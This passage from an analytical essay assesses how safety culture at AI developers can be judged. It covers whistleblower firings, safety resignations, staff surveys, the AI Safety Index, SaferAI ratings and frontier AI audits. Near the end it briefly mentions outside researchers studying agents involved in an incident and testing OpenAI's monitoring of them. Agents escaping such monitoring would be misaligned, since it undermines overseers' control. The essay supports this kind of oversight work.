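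Tribunals can eventually test allegations that first appear in news stories. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in Britain, claimed that the company had retaliated after she reported a manager's sexual comments to clients. A judge dismissed all three of her claims. The case did not concern AI safety, but it is a reason to treat untested allegations as provisional. If a company settles a case confidentially, outsiders may never get a finding.

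### The three researchers OpenAI fired in October

The dismissals that bear most directly on AI safety came after the institute had collected its evidence. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that the case involved work with an outside organization that evaluates AI, and that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the weeks before.

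Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) describes an October 8 open letter in which three safety researchers fired by OpenAI denied mishandling sensitive information. They addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety committees, among others, and warned that the company's messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

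Any serious company might fire people who leaked its secrets, so how to judge these firings depends largely on what the staff shared. OpenAI said only that its investigation had found sensitive information handled outside the company's procedures. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, agreed that safety researchers shouldn't be free to disclose technical secrets at will, but argued that whether such a drastic step was justified depended crucially on the type of information. Sharing details of how to break into OpenAI's systems would be very different from sharing a test result that the outside group needed to do its job.

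An OpenAI researcher would have had little written protection for sharing a concern with an evaluation group. OpenAI's policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce laws, and an evaluation group isn't one. In July the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for protecting people who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, while Anthropic and Google each got 10.

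To settle the case, it would help to know whether the researchers had asked for permission, what answer they got, and how OpenAI has treated similar breaches by staff who were not public critics. If it only warned a product manager for a comparable leak, the firings would look much more like retaliation. In the Fenwick example, a credible case of retaliation had a ratio of 0.25. The public evidence here is much weaker, so a ratio of about 0.7 seems fair.

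The researchers' warning about fear could be right even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke will probably avoid anything that resembles what they did, including ordinary cooperation with outside evaluators. OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling its staff exactly what is prohibited, without publishing the secrets involved.

### What departures say about a company

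People who resign over safety are often well informed, but they may be objecting to the technology, to a business decision or to the way their employer treats concerns. Only the last kind of objection is much help in judging the path described above.

Resignations in February 2026 show why the reasons for a departure matter. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI, objected to its specific decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic, wrote of constant pressure at the company to set aside what matters most, but gave no example of a concern it had ignored, so his complaint is too general to check. My Privacy Blog's *The AI Safety Exodus* counted six of xAI's 12 co-founders as having left by then, but founders leave young companies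 for many reasons unrelated to safety.

What people give up by leaving helps to show whether they are sincere. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Giving up that equity is strong evidence that he sincerely believes AI could end humanity. His resignation is weak evidence about Anthropic's culture, though, because Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) also reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

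David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October is more informative. Robinson led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that the problem was OpenAI's culture, not a missing rule. According to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026), he thought the company moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants.

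Robinson's criticism matches Hudson's description of a reactive organization. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" whose scale grows as models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. One reasonable defense of its approach is that early releases reveal hazards nobody would have thought to test for. This defense is stronger for sycophancy than for a model that can break into other companies' systems.

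Some online commenters objected that people who quit on grounds of conscience should disclose how much equity they held and sold. Disclosure would help readers judge motives, but wealth is ambiguous evidence, because it makes leaving less of a financial sacrifice and also frees people to say what they had long thought. Robinson's argument deserves weight mainly because he had written the documents outsiders use to judge OpenAI.

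Counting departures is a poor way to compare companies. A large developer will lose more people than a small one, and a developer that never hired safety researchers can't lose any. Departures also tend to rise when employees can easily sell their shares, whatever is happening to safety.

### Two readings of the Axios report

On November 24, 2026, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) described the sources as employees, but Mills also referred to sources outside the two companies.

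The report fits a company with open internal debate. Staff were arguing about whether to release or even train models, which people in a pathological organization would hardly dare to do. People raised some of the same worries publicly, under their own names. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". In November, Altman promoted a new proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits. Both companies told Mills about steps that could slow them down, including Anthropic's delay to pretraining.

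It also fits a company whose internal channels have failed. People who trust their managers to act have less reason to talk to a reporter. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that those executives would choose profit over safety. On this reading, staff raised the concern but did not persuade the people in charge.

Both readings could be right about the same company. Researchers may argue freely with one another while a few executives make the decision. A source who strongly disagreed with a decision may also have had a full hearing before going to the press to reopen it, so a leak alone doesn't show that nobody listened.

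Suppose that, if staff were working with equally alarming models, such a story would emerge from 50 percent of proactive companies and 60 percent of others. The likelihood ratio would be about 0.83, so the story would be only weak evidence that a company isn't proactive. The report also combines two companies, so it can't be used to compare them. It would be far more useful to know whether the sources had raised their worries formally and, if so, who replied and what they said.

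A lack of leaks is also hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute treats it as a sign that a company resolves issues internally, but staff would also stay silent if they feared losing equity or being sued.

### Asking staff directly

A good survey could detect a fear of speaking up that leaks and resignations only suggest. Psychological safety is the belief that people can speak up, admit mistakes or disagree without suffering for it. The standard measure comes from Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson, who in 1999 had members of work teams rate seven statements, including "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you" and one about whether members can bring up tough issues. Researchers reverse the scores on the negative statements, average each person's answers, then average across the team. They also check that teammates broadly agree, since the aim is to measure a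 shared belief.

The Future of Life Institute suggests a simpler benchmark, an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". The percentage is hard to interpret without the response rate, because frightened employees may be the least likely to answer. If 400 of 1,000 employees answer and 80 percent of them agree, the company passes. But if only half of the other 600 would have agreed, the true figure for all staff is 62 percent, which is below the benchmark.

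A company-wide average can also hide the views of the group that matters most. A developer with 5,000 employees could report 90 percent agreement even if only half of the 200 people who test its models agreed. The developer should therefore report results separately for safety, research and product staff, provided the groups are large enough that individuals can't be identified.

Nobody has yet published a survey that shows how safe staff at particular frontier developers feel raising concerns. The closest attempt is an anonymous survey by AIWI and Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what discourages people from speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI has promised a report but has published no results so far. Even when it does, the survey won't rank companies, and respondents don't have to name their employer.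 Participation is voluntary, so people with grievances may be more likely to respond. AIWI's promise to collect no metadata also seems to conflict with its plan to monitor "metadata on survey completion" to catch fake responses, which could put off cautious employees.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by a marketing company, Movchan Agency, in which 82 percent of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in a meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent of respondents mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent mentioned losing equity. Nothing shows that the respondents worked at frontier developers, and the question combined safety with ordinary doubts about a product's accuracy. The figure is not reliable evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, though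 fear of losing equity is plausible at companies that pay so much of their staff's wages in shares.

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a study commissioned by the US government in which workers at leading AI companies expressed serious concerns about safety in interviews. Interviews can reveal how a channel for raising concerns fails, but they don't show how common the failure is.

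Surveys of managers are no substitute for asking staff. beSpacific's *Creating psychological safety in the AI era* summarizes an MIT Technology Review Insights survey on psychological safety and AI, in which 500 business leaders reported high levels of psychological safety. These leaders mostly use AI rather than develop it, and bad news is slow to reach managers, as it is in offshore oil.

### What a developer could publish

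Companies in other industries already publish some of the missing information. The Future of Life Institute reports that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens release yearly whistleblowing statistics. An AI developer could do the same without naming anyone or revealing how a model works.

| Figure | What it would tell outsiders | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns per 1,000 staff, by broad topic | Whether people use the channel | A rise can mean more hazards or more trust. |
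| Median time to a first reply and to a final answer | Whether reports get stuck | An automatic email counts as a reply. |
| Share of concerns that investigators found justified | Whether investigations ever side with the person who reported | The company decides what counts as justified. |
| Retaliation complaints and their outcomes | Whether speaking up is risky | Frightened people don't complain. |
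| Decisions changed because of a concern | Whether the last step works | The company could count trivial changes. |

In earlier research in hospitals, Edmondson found that nursing units with better leadership recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. So a developer whose staff raise twice as many concerns after it improves its reporting channel may have become safer.

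The most valuable figure to publish would be the number of decisions changed because staff raised concerns, particularly with a sentence on each important case, such as "we postponed a launch by nine days after a tester questioned how we had measured deception". This figure is harder to fake than a policy, because a company whose staff never change a decision would have to publish a zero or invent something its own employees would recognize as false.

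The main practical risk is that readers could identify people from small counts. If only two people raised concerns about biological weapons, their colleagues might guess who they were. To reduce this risk, companies can combine categories or report any number below five as "fewer than five". Lawyers may also worry that a count of justified complaints will attract lawsuits, but a yearly total reveals much less than the incident reports OpenAI and Anthropic have already published.

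AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* provides evidence that raising concerns sometimes leads to change. It documents six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other large technology companies. One insider's reports to US regulators contributed to the recall of two million vehicles. These cases became known because somebody went outside the company. Concerns that a manager heard, investigated and fixed within a week leave no public trace, but a proactive company should be able to count many of them.

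## Judging the external ratings

An outsider who doesn't have time to weigh every disclosure, delay and dismissal can use external ratings of AI companies. But a rating helps in judging safety culture only if a better culture would raise the score and better paperwork alone would not.

The two ratings closest to this subject are the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year, and the scores that SaferAI, a nonprofit specializing in risk management, gives companies' safety frameworks.

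### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 edition of the index covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai; and the French company Mistral. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (a company's preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

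Most of the evidence was public, such as system cards, policies, research papers, test results and news reports. The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before the Hugging Face incident and before OpenAI fired three safety researchers.

Seven experts in AI and its governance then read the evidence and gave each company one letter grade per domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so one expert could base a governance grade mainly on a company's legal structure and another on how it treats whistleblowers. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

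| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI has a C on the scorecard, but the same score appears as a C+, which is worth 2.3, in the accompanying text. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade by a full letter, its overall score would rise by about 0.04 (1 ÷ 4 ÷ 6). That would lift OpenAI to a C+ and Anthropic to a B−. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to depend on one reviewer.

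Leaving the weights to experts has an advantage over a fixed table of points, because a reviewer can notice when a company's conduct contradicts its policy. Reviewers found such contradictions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't tell why a company got its grade. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that every reviewer gave a C or that half gave a B and half a D.

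The index also isn't designed to separate voluntary from legally required conduct. The institute gave reviewers a summary of laws such as California's SB 53 as background and let them decide how to use it, so a company can earn credit for a policy the law required. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A developer might decline to sign for reasons unrelated to how it handles hazards.

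### The standard for reporting culture, and the evidence behind it

The index's closest measure of culture is "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", one of four indicators in the governance domain. If the six domains were weighted equally, and so were the indicators within each, it would account for about 4 percent of the overall grade (1 ÷ 4 ÷ 6).

In the institute's description of good practice, leaders praise internal critics, and the company promises publicly not to use old confidentiality agreements against people who raise safety concerns. At least 70 percent of such a company's staff say in an anonymous survey that they can raise concerns without fear. The company has had no credible cases of retaliation in the past 24 months, and few leaks. Reviewers should give evidence from those 24 months twice the weight of older evidence.

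This is a demanding standard, and it rightly concerns conduct more than policy. But the evidence the reviewers received covers only part of it.

| What the standard asks for | What the reviewers received |
|---|---|
| A staff survey with at least 70 percent agreement | No survey results for any company |
| No credible retaliation in 24 months | Reports of disputes at several companies, some of them older |
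| A promise not to enforce old agreements | Anthropic's promise from 2024, and Meta's attempt to enforce an agreement |
| Leaders who praise internal critics | No examples |
| Few leaks | One set of leaked documents, from xAI |

None of the whistleblowing questions in the company survey covered staff survey results, so a company with an excellent result would have had to volunteer it in a box for extra comments.

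Many of the disputes had little to do with AI safety. William Huesman, a former Google Cloud director, alleged retaliation after reporting a supervisor's misconduct, including frequent intoxication at work. Alibaba fired a woman in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. The leaked xAI documents were about the company asking more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train its chatbot.

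Such cases can still discourage staff from speaking up, but they are weak evidence of how a developer would treat an engineer who reports that a model's summaries are false. Two of the Google cases came from its cloud and sales businesses, but the grade is for Google DeepMind. A company of Google's size will also have more employment disputes than a small developer, and the institute does not adjust for the number of staff.

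The evidence about Anthropic on this indicator was mainly its 2024 promise, its support for SB 53 and the lack of any known retaliation. This record is better than Meta's, but it doesn't show how safe Anthropic's staff feel. Anthropic's B also reflects its legal structure and written policy.

The institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It also says that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The governance grade is therefore best read as a judgement of a company's visible accountability that includes some evidence about its culture.

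### Whether few leaks show health or silence

A company can have few leaks because its staff are afraid just as easily as because it is well managed. Suppose staff at each of three companies have 100 serious safety concerns in a year.

| Company | Concerns resolved internally | Concerns left unresolved | Chance that an unresolved concern leaks | Expected leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 90 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
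| Middling | 50 | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Fearful | 10 | 90 | 1% | 0.9 |

A ranking by leaks would put the fearful company first, just ahead of the open one, and the middling company last. A company could also drop in the ranking for improving. If staff at the fearful company became as willing to talk as staff elsewhere before managers learned to resolve their concerns, its expected number of leaks would rise from 0.9 to 9.

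The number of concerns that staff raise internally would help tell these companies apart. Many internal reports and few leaks suggest that the reporting channels work, while few of either suggest that staff are keeping their concerns to themselves.

The comparison also depends on press attention. Reporters follow OpenAI closely, so few leaks in a year there would mean more than few leaks at a company they seldom cover. The institute relies on investigative journalism to learn about undisclosed company practices, so a company whose employees never talk can benefit both from a low leak count and from a shortage of other unfavorable evidence. An assessor who doesn't know how many concerns staff raise internally should treat a low leak count as almost no evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

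### How one framework scored 75 percent for risk culture

SaferAI rates the frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the work.

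The researchers score each criterion from 0 to 100 percent. A framework gets 0 if it does not mention a practice, 25 if it gives limited information, 50 if it gives a decent account with important gaps, and 75 if it covers the practice in substantial detail. Scores of 10, 90 and 100 are also possible. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check these scores much more easily than the index's grades.

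Anthropic scored highest overall at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 and G42, an Emirati company, at 24. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8. A framework that combined the best existing answer on every criterion would score 54 percent.

One criterion asks for a strong risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 percent. Its framework describes "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers", interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs, and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 50 percent for mandatory training in information security, and xAI scored 50 percent for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less.

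The 75 percent measures how well NVIDIA's framework describes practices expected of a proactive company, such as asking engineers about early warning signs. The researchers read only the frameworks. They did not interview NVIDIA's engineers, check how often the company holds drills or find out whether a drill has ever changed anything. They acknowledge that a company may not follow through on its commitments, and that their criteria test whether a commitment is present, not whether the process is good. If another company copied NVIDIA's paragraphs into its own framework, it should get the same score on this criterion.

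The scores for speaking up show how far documents and conduct can differ. xAI scored 75 percent because it promises whistleblower protections in its framework. Yet reviewers for the AI Safety Index gave xAI an F for governance and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Stelling and colleagues themselves note that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card after promising to share its evaluation results. OpenAI scored only 25 percent because it mentions a whistleblowing policy in its framework without promising not to retaliate, although its separate policy forbids retaliation.

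Another SaferAI criterion is closer to the line between calculative and proactive, although it doesn't mention culture. It covers whether a framework sets out a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, for instance through open-ended testing. Every company scored 0 or 10 percent. These scores support the view that companies build their frameworks around hazards they already know about, but they are too similar to distinguish one company's culture from another's.

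It also doesn't show that the companies never search. Anthropic described open-ended testing in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues did not credit such papers because a paper may describe a single experiment that the company has since dropped. This was sensible because they were rating lasting commitments, but it also excludes voluntary work such as Anthropic's search of its old test runs, which is more useful for judging culture than a promise to search would be.

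An assessor can still use SaferAI's work to establish what a company has promised. The published quotations make it easier to tell whether a safety drill or an outside audit went beyond the company's framework or only carried it out. The assessor should check which version of a policy was rated, because the paper rates Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026.

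The two ratings also overlap, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, though the institute's own reviewers decided the grades. Good results from both are therefore weaker evidence than good results from two independent ratings would be.

### What to do with missing evidence

For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the institute found no public record of whistleblowing incidents, retaliation, disputed agreements or leaks. Some of its reviewers thought this left little to evaluate, while others pointed out that it also meant no reported incidents to hold against the companies. All three received an F for governance.

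Alibaba received a D−, even though the evidence included its firing of a woman who had reported an assault. That case counted for less because it was nearly five years old. Alibaba has a public code of ethics that refers to whistleblower rules, whereas Z.ai has published no whistleblowing policy and skipped that part of the survey. Alibaba's published code may have counted for more than Z.ai's lack of known scandals.

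Raters can handle gaps in the evidence in several ways. The institute counted gaps as zeros when it scored whistleblowing policies, and SaferAI left companies without a published framework unrated. A rater could also publish a range. Suppose a rater scores 37 items from 0 to 4 but has evidence on only ten, which average 2. Counting the gaps as zeros gives an overall average of about 0.5, while leaving them out gives 2. The true average could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 3.5, and a reader who sees a single figure can't tell how much evidence was missing.

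A low score for missing evidence is easier to defend when the company had promised to provide that evidence. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, committed at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publishing safety frameworks, but neither had done so by the time the institute collected its evidence. DeepSeek never made that commitment, so its missing framework is not a broken promise.

Reviewers also found that Mistral's leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI. Leaders who dismiss a whole class of hazards are unlikely to encourage staff to look for them, so this finding counts against Mistral more than its unpublished whistleblowing policy does. The company says it has such a policy and an anonymous reporting channel.

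### Whether the criteria are fair to Chinese companies

The index gives considerable weight to public documents, and companies in different countries have different reasons to publish them. American developers often announce voluntary commitments. Binding rules require Chinese developers to register their algorithms, complete security assessments before launch and label AI-generated content. They can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover. Even official technical standards that are voluntary often work as requirements in practice.

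The institute tried to allow for this. It gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation and warned them that the scarcity of voluntary commitments in China may partly reflect different expectations. The panel included Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. But the institute made no numerical adjustment and left the matter to the reviewers' judgement.

A missing whistleblowing policy can be stronger evidence in one country than in another. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of proactive American developers publish one and 40 percent of other American developers do. A missing policy then has a likelihood ratio of 0.33 (20 ÷ 60), which is fairly strong evidence against the company being proactive. If the figures in China were 15 and 10 percent, the ratio would be 0.94 (85 ÷ 90), and a missing policy would be almost no evidence either way.

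Other criteria may favor Chinese companies. According to the institute, China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, particularly in AI safety. Staff there may have more reason to stay silent, so the lack of reported retaliation at DeepSeek is weaker evidence of a healthy culture than it would be at a company in California.

Different disclosure habits do not explain the whole gap either. The institute found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address frontier AI risks, so the documents companies give regulators may not cover those risks. Reviewers called it "complete passivity" to leave the gravest risks entirely to government guidance. The criticism is also fair under Hudson's model, because a company that waits for the government to name a hazard is not proactive.

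Chinese developers can also choose to answer questions, as Z.ai did when it returned the survey. It reported that in the previous 12 months it had tested withdrawing a model quickly and had run a live emergency drill. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but the same is true of most of the American companies' answers. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not return the survey.

The low grades are a reasonable measure of what the public can check. They are much weaker evidence of what happens inside the companies, and for DeepSeek an assessor should record the culture as unknown. The Future of Life Institute's public summary recommends ways for companies to raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort", which for Z.ai include adopting and publicizing a whistleblowing policy. Z.ai should do this because staff need to know their rights, but a higher grade afterwards would not show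 that anyone there had become more willing to listen.

### How nuclear assessors study culture from inside

Assessors in the nuclear industry can go into a plant and talk to the people who run it. The IAEA combines several methods, including staff surveys, interviews, observation and document review. A survey can reach everyone but gives little explanation. Interviews provide the explanations, observation shows what people do rather than what they say they do, and documents record decisions that people may have forgotten or prefer not to mention.

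Suppose a team used these methods at the company where the engineer reported a model's false summaries.

| Method | What the team finds |
|---|---|
| Survey | 85 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns. |
| Interviews | Testers say that reviewers usually close unusual reports within a day. |
| Observation | At a launch meeting, managers go through the release criteria and ask the testers nothing else. |
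| Documents | Of 60 reports about problems outside the criteria, 55 led to no further test. |

Taken together, the results suggest a calculative company, where people can speak freely but little happens afterwards. The survey alone would make the company look healthy. The IAEA's approach is valuable because one method can correct another, and the Norwegian platform study mentioned earlier shows how far results from different methods can differ.

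Inside assessments have weaknesses too. Employees may behave better while assessors are watching, and they may doubt that their interviews will stay confidential. Managers may steer the assessors towards their best groups, so the assessors need to choose whom they meet and speak to enough people in each part of the company. An inside assessment also produces a detailed description, which is harder to compare across companies than a letter grade.

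### What auditors of AI companies could examine

Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI developers in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that auditors should examine a company as a whole, because it can protect its public product well while controlling an internal model badly. The governance part of the audit includes culture. For example, if interviews revealed a habit of cutting corners, that could help auditors decide where to look for weak safeguards.

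The proposal has four levels of assurance.

| Level | Length | What auditors could learn about culture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | How key staff describe the company's structure and reporting lines |
| 2 | At least several months | How people in safety, security, policy and product roles make decisions, and whether the records agree |
| 3 | Several years | Anything that worries the auditors, since they could examine any area |
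| 4 | Continuous | Whether the company is actively trying to deceive them |

The second level is the lowest that would help much in telling a calculative culture from a proactive one. Auditors would read release checklists, decision records and logs of concerns staff had escalated, and compare written policy with what people do. They could find the engineer's closed ticket and ask the reviewer why a missing criterion was enough reason to close it.

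Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected the second level to become practical by the middle of the year, if auditors and companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. The third and fourth levels were not yet feasible. They warn that audits at the first two levels may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception.

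The methods listed for those two levels include interviews and documents, but not a survey of all staff or observation of ordinary meetings. Auditors could add both fairly cheaply. A survey might reach people who are afraid to speak in an interview, and observation would give auditors evidence beyond what staff remember and what managers chose to write down.

Independence would be harder to secure. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who get most of their income from a few large clients. There are so few frontier developers that an AI auditor could easily end up in that position. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and exploring ways for someone other than the developer to pay for audits.

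Nobody is publicly known to have done a full assessment of this kind at an AI developer. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not exist as of December 2025, and that outside assessors rarely looked at safety culture. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level, but that review examined the company's assessment of a risk, not its safety culture. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI twice, first to study the agents in the Hugging Face incident and then to test the company's monitoring, but neither project set out to assess culture.

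### What each method can and cannot show

| Method | What it can show about the line between calculative and proactive | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, overall grade | Whether a company has the tests, policies and published documents typical of the calculative stage | Whether staff act on hazards that those documents leave out |
| AI Safety Index, reporting-culture indicator | Whether known retaliation or silencing makes a proactive culture less likely | Whether a company with no known cases is healthy or merely quiet |
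| SaferAI's framework ratings | Which searches, drills and protections a company has promised | Whether it keeps those promises or does more than it promised |
| Inside assessment of the kind the IAEA uses | How people treat unexpected hazards, and how this differs between teams | Whether the same habits will last, or how likely an accident is |
| Frontier AI audit, level 1 | Whether a company's claims about one system hold up, and who is responsible for it | How staff across the company handle hazards outside the rules |
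| Frontier AI audit, level 2 | Whether decisions match policy, and what managers did about concerns that no policy covered | With confidence, whether managers hid the most damaging records |
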